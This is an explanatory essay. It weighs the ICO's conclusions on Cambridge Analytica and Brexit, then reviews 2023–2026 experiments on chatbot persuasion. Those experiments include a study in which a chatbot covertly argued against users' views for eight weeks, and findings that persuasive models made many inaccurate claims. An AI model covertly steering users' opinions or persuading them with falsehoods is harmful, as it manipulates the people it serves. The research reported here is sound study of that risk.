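Any advertiser on Facebook could have done this. Denham also confirmed that AggregateIQ's targeting had divided voters by how persuadable they seemed. That supports what Cadwalladr said about how Vote Leave chose its "tiny sliver" of voters, but not the inference that stolen profiles helped to choose them.

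### Was the firm cleared?

The New Statesman (2020) called the findings "underwhelming to many, and devastating to some". Most headlines were about Brexit. Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn’t Involved in Brexit Campaign, ICO Says* (2020) was close to Denham's words, and Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica ‘not involved’ in EU referendum, finds ICO* reported that she had "cleared" the firm of significant involvement in the referendum. City A.M.'s *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules* went further and said she had found no evidence of illegal activity.

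Denham's office had prosecuted SCL Elections, one of the group's companies, for failing to comply with an enforcement notice, and she reported a fine of £18,000. Nix was serving a seven-year ban on being a company director. Facebook had paid the ICO £500,000, Vote Leave £40,000 and Leave.EU £15,000. Denham (2020), in *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO’s investigation*, added that she would also have looked to act against Cambridge Analytica if it had kept trading.

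In *The collapse of the Cambridge Analytica conspiracy theory*, the columnist Brendan O'Neill read the letter as refuting the belief that the firm had manipulated people into voting Leave. He was largely right about the firm and the referendum. But "conspiracy theory" is a poor name for the story, because Denham had confirmed its central fact, that the Facebook data had been taken.

García Martínez, the former Facebook manager, was angrier with Confessore, whose tweets he called revisionist. He said that *The New York Times* and other outlets had spent years lending credence to claims that people in advertising considered laughable. This is a fair complaint about the coverage in general, but Confessore's original story was also about how the firm got the data, and that part has held up.

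Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, accepted in *Bigger than Cambridge Analytica* that there was no evidence of the firm operating in the referendum, but pointed out that Britain's main parties were still trying to profile every voter. If Cambridge Analytica's methods were as ordinary as Denham found, closing the firm did little to stop others from using them.

### Lucas's objections and Denham's answers

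Ian Lucas, a former Labour MP, had sat on the parliamentary sub-committee that investigated disinformation. In *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, Lucas (2020) argued that the headlines had refuted a claim of a link between the firm and the Leave campaigns. He wrote that the link was a valid question but "not an allegation that informed inquirers had ever made".

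This is hard to accept. In her 2019 talk, Cadwalladr had said that the company "worked for both Trump and Brexit", and that the two campaigns involved "the same data". Denham had said something similar. In *The real story of Cambridge Analytica and Brexit*, James Ball quotes her telling BBC radio listeners in July 2018 that Cambridge Analytica had used the harvested profiles in the presidential campaign "and in the referendum". The journalist who broke the story and the regulator investigating it would both seem to count as informed inquirers. Lucas also overstated the American finding by writing that the ICO had confirmed the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data to support Trump, when Denham had said only that she suspected it.

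Lucas's complaints about the investigation are better. One concerns Vote Leave and BeLeave, a smaller Leave campaign that also used AggregateIQ. Facebook first told the ICO that the two campaigns used three of the same target audiences, which would have been a sign of the coordination that Cadwalladr alleged. AggregateIQ replied that a junior employee had made a mistake while setting up BeLeave's account, and that the company had corrected it the next day, before any advertisements went to those audiences. Denham accepted this and cited the company's internal policy against sharing data between campaigns, but such a policy is weak evidence that no data was shared. She also said that her staff had found no other sign of sharing. That is stronger evidence, but Lucas had reason to want to see the analysis.

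He also accused Denham of contradicting the Canadian regulators over consent. Vote Leave said in its privacy notice that it might use people's details to keep them up to date with the campaign, among other things, but did not mention giving those details to Facebook. AggregateIQ argued that Facebook was just another way of contacting people, like email. The Canadian regulators disagreed, reasoning that someone who gives a campaign an email address expects emails and does not expect Facebook to study their profile to find similar voters. They concluded that AggregateIQ had lacked adequate consent.

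Denham reported no breach by the referendum campaigns serious enough for further formal action. She did not say whether she thought the consent was adequate. The conflict is narrower than Lucas suggested, because the Canadians applied Canadian law to a Canadian company and made no finding against Vote Leave. But his question deserved an answer, especially because Denham later told MPs that lookalike audiences can count as personal information.

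Denham made that remark on 26 January 2021, in evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee published as *Online harms and the ethics of data* (2021). Kevin Brennan, one of the MPs, asked why the committee had received a letter when her office had promised a report. She replied that the letter was extensive and covered the subject when taken together with her three earlier reports and her enforcement work. Lucas had also complained that the ICO withheld its material from a US Senate committee. Denham said that the Senate committee had never asked for it, and that she had shared data and analysis with the FTC.

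Brennan then raised documents that Brittany Kaiser had published since the letter, which he said pointed to a contractual partnership between Cambridge Analytica and AggregateIQ. He added that the Canadians had found AggregateIQ using Cambridge Analytica's datasets illegally, which was true of its American work. Denham said Kaiser's material could be relevant but she would need to question witnesses about it, and offered the MPs a private briefing. She said her office had not found a close relationship between the two companies "at the time, in terms of the referendum".

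Denham's own letter had described evidence of "a very close relationship" between AggregateIQ and SCL. Witnesses had called AggregateIQ the Canadian branch of SCL, and SCL had paid some of its Facebook advertising bills directly. AggregateIQ maintained that it was only a software developer working for a client. Denham's two statements are compatible if she meant that the companies were close in their American work but did not work together on the referendum. Cadwalladr had pressed the question in 2018 of why several Leave campaigns had all hired AggregateIQ, but Denham wrote that her office had not investigated their motives.

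## 2023–2026: Experiments on AI persuasion, and Cadwalladr's warnings about AI

David Karpf had doubted that Trump's small communications staff could write a separate message for each of 32 personality types. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it in minutes. They also made psychographic targeting much easier to test, because researchers could generate tailored messages and assign them at random, which Matz and colleagues could not do on Facebook.

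The argument over Cambridge Analytica had mostly confused two questions, whether a message persuades people at all and whether tailoring it to the reader makes it more persuasive. If a generic appeal to save an emergency department raises support for a candidate by 8 percentage points, and a version tailored to each reader raises it by 8.5, the appeal works very well but the personal data adds only half a point.

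### Does tailoring help?

Early results were mixed. In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues found that choosing the best advertisement for each kind of person could beat other strategies by 70 percent or more, but mainly on one of the two policy issues they tested. Using more than one fact about the person added nothing. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages tailored to people's demographic and political attributes. The messages were persuasive, but no more so than GPT-4's best untargeted message. Two psychologists objected that this did not show tailoring to be useless. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), writing that they had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and that later work might well find an advantage.

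In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) came closest to what Cambridge Analytica had sold, because they matched political advertisements to personality. They found a small advantage in all four of their studies. They estimated that if 100,000 people saw matched advertisements instead of moderately mismatched ones, another 2,490 would be persuaded. They counted people as persuaded if their rating of how persuasive the advertisement seemed passed the middle of a five-point scale. People can give a high rating to an advertisement they already agreed with, so the estimate does not show how many votes would change.

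Some of the same researchers then tested pop-up warnings. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that matched advertisements were still more persuasive when people were warned. If so, whatever advantage matching has does not depend on secrecy.

The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2 percent higher odds of moving the participant towards its side than a human opponent without them. If the human succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would succeed about 64 times in 100. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly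 cites the figure as the gain from personalisation, when it also includes the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. GPT-4 did not reliably beat people without the facts, so the facts may well have helped, but by an uncertain amount.

A much larger test found that personalisation added little to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 91,000 conversations in which 19 language models tried to change British adults' minds on 707 political issues. In the simplest form of personalisation, the model saw the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. In more elaborate forms, the researchers added nine demographic and political facts and used all of this to train the model or to choose among its possible replies. They measured the persuasive effect as the difference in opinion between people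 who had the conversation and a comparable group who did not. Personalisation increased this effect by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than one point.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared tailored messages with different alternatives. A message written for the wrong kind of person can do worse than a generic one, as Hersh had found with campaign appeals. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a pair of experiments on charity appeals, found that mismatched appeals consistently raised less than generic ones, while matched appeals raised more in only one of the two experiments, where the human writers were addressing their own demographic group. Comparing matched messages with mismatched ones therefore exaggerates the benefit of matching, as it did in Matz and colleagues' cosmetics campaign.

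Conversation probably also makes a prepared profile less useful. Someone arguing with a chatbot about the emergency department will soon mention an elderly mother or a dislike of taxes, and the chatbot can respond to that without a file on them. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because tailoring showed no clear benefit in written messages either. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Lisa Argyle and colleagues found that AI messages moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and that neither customising them nor turning them into a conversation demonstrably beat a single generic message.

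None of these experiments gave a chatbot people's Big Five scores and then measured whether it changed their opinions. Supporters of psychographics can fairly say that age, party and stated opinions are a poor substitute for personality. But stated opinions are arguably more useful to a persuader than a personality score guessed from Likes, and using them added less than a point to the persuasive effect.

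### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Other changes helped considerably more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated these gains:

| Change | Added persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
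| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Some techniques that are well established in psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Persuading people with factual claims is very different from what Wylie described, which was a system that looked for people's fears and played on them.

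The researchers' automated checks rated 81 percent of the claims accurate overall, but only 62 percent of those the newer GPT-4o made when instructed to use facts. Lying does not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. A model that has to produce many claims quickly may just get more of them wrong.

By 2026 AI could beat very good human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved people's views on British policies by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. The researchers then gave participants £1 and let them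 donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, AI raised about 21 pence more per person and the canvassers raised about 7 pence more.

Speed seems to explain most of AI's lead in changing opinions. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models produced nearly 300 words at once. When the researchers ran a further experiment that made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models only tied with debaters who had trained against them. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

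### From a paid conversation to a vote

In 2025, Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, and Sacha Altay argued that fears about AI and elections were overblown. Simon updated the argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He accepts the experimental results but thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, since researchers pay participants to sit through an argument and campaigns usually can't.

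The results on candidates look more modest than the results on policies. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk to a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a think-tank summary, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements in 2016 and 2020. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports an effect of about ten points in Canada and Poland. Advertisements themselves have little effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that they move vote choice by 0.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A likely Trump voter who moves 3.9 points towards Harris will also usually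 still vote for Trump.

None of these experiments measured votes. The nearest is probably *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which AI conversations raised the share of people signing petitions by 19.7 percentage points, a large effect on behavior. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that led people to act, so the most effective technique for changing opinions may not be the most effective for winning votes. Signing a petition at the end of a conversation is also much easier than turning out to vote weeks later, after hearing from the other side.

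Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign could hold its conversations in the last week before a vote, as Vote Leave did with its advertisements, but its opponents could do the same.

The best test of Simon's argument appeared in November 2026. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by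 the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

This is fairly direct evidence against the fear that a machine could change people's politics without their noticing. But it is one experiment on one policy, and people who seldom discussed the economy with their chatbot would have received little of the treatment. A company willing to steer conversations towards politics might persuade more people, though it would be more obvious. If 20 million British voters used a chatbot that always argued for the same side, even a one-point shift would come to 200,000 people, about a third of the number who would have had to change sides to reverse the Brexit result.

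Campaigns have had less success getting people to talk to chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of American campaigns that text voters with AI chatbots, including that of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the blogger Karthik Tadepalli cites one campaign's report that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting a million people would bring 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. Even if a tenth of the 17,000 people who replied changed their vote, the campaign would gain 1,700 votes.

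In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) treated reaching voters and persuading them as separate steps. Simon reports their estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but it hardly amounts to a new kind of power over voters.

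Tadepalli also points out that Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms and lost badly, doing worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how they would have done without the advertisements, and AI-generated videos have little in common with the long conversations that worked in the experiments. Simon's argument about attention is much stronger, and the 2026 results mostly support it. It applies less well to people who already ask a chatbot about politics, because whoever runs the chatbot already has their attention.

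### What Cadwalladr says about AI

Cadwalladr returned to TED in April 2025, shortly before she left *The Observer*. In the talk, which she published in her newsletter as *Speaking truth to tech gods* (2025), she called the alliance between Trump and the heads of the big technology companies a coup. She said the 87 million Facebook profiles were "chicken feed" next to the data now within their reach, "but it is the blueprint". As an example, she cited Elon Musk's team gaining access to data at the US Treasury. She compared Instagram to the Stasi, the East German secret police, and said the first great AI apocalypse, "total information collapse", had already arrived.

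She explained the point about data more fully to Democracy Now! that June. The American government holds people's tax and social security records, commercial brokers sell details of what people buy, and social media holds much of the rest. She said Palantir, a data-analysis company and military contractor, was merging such collections and using generative AI to draw inferences about individuals. When asked how this worked, she said she wished she knew. By November, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How to Survive the "Broligarchy"* (2025) was introducing her as a critic of "techno-authoritarianism", in which technology companies actively help an authoritarian government. She had also helped start a publication, The Nerve.

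Very little of this depends on whether psychographic targeting works. A government that wants to deport someone has to find them, whether or not an advertisement could change their mind. Bad predictions are more worrying here than in Cambridge Analytica's case, so Kogan's defence that his profiles were mostly wrong would not be reassuring. If the firm misjudged someone's neuroticism, it wasted an advertisement. On Democracy Now!, Cadwalladr gave the example of a person who is confused with a suspected terrorist in the merged data because they share a name.

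Cadwalladr's worry about concentrated power depends partly on whether AI can persuade, but hardly at all on whether it knows the reader's personality. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern. If rival campaigns all rely on the same few models, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models will argue for. That seems a reasonable concern about campaigns that use AI openly, but the one-point result suggests that covert steering of ordinary users is less dangerous than Cadwalladr's talk implies.

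"Information collapse" is harder to assess, because she never says what would count as one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives her some support. Nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued either for or against it, and the chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. But later corrections reversed the increase, and telling the model to stick to accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. So AI can spread false beliefs if its operators want it to or don't care, but that is far from evidence that a collapse has already happened.

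The "blueprint" is a good description of how Cambridge Analytica collected and merged data, but a poor one of how AI persuades. Cadwalladr told the TED audience, "It's always the data," but the chatbots in these experiments changed people's minds by making many claims, and using personal information about those people made the chatbots almost no more persuasive. Stricter privacy law would make it harder to build the merged databases she fears, but would do little to stop a persuasive chatbot.
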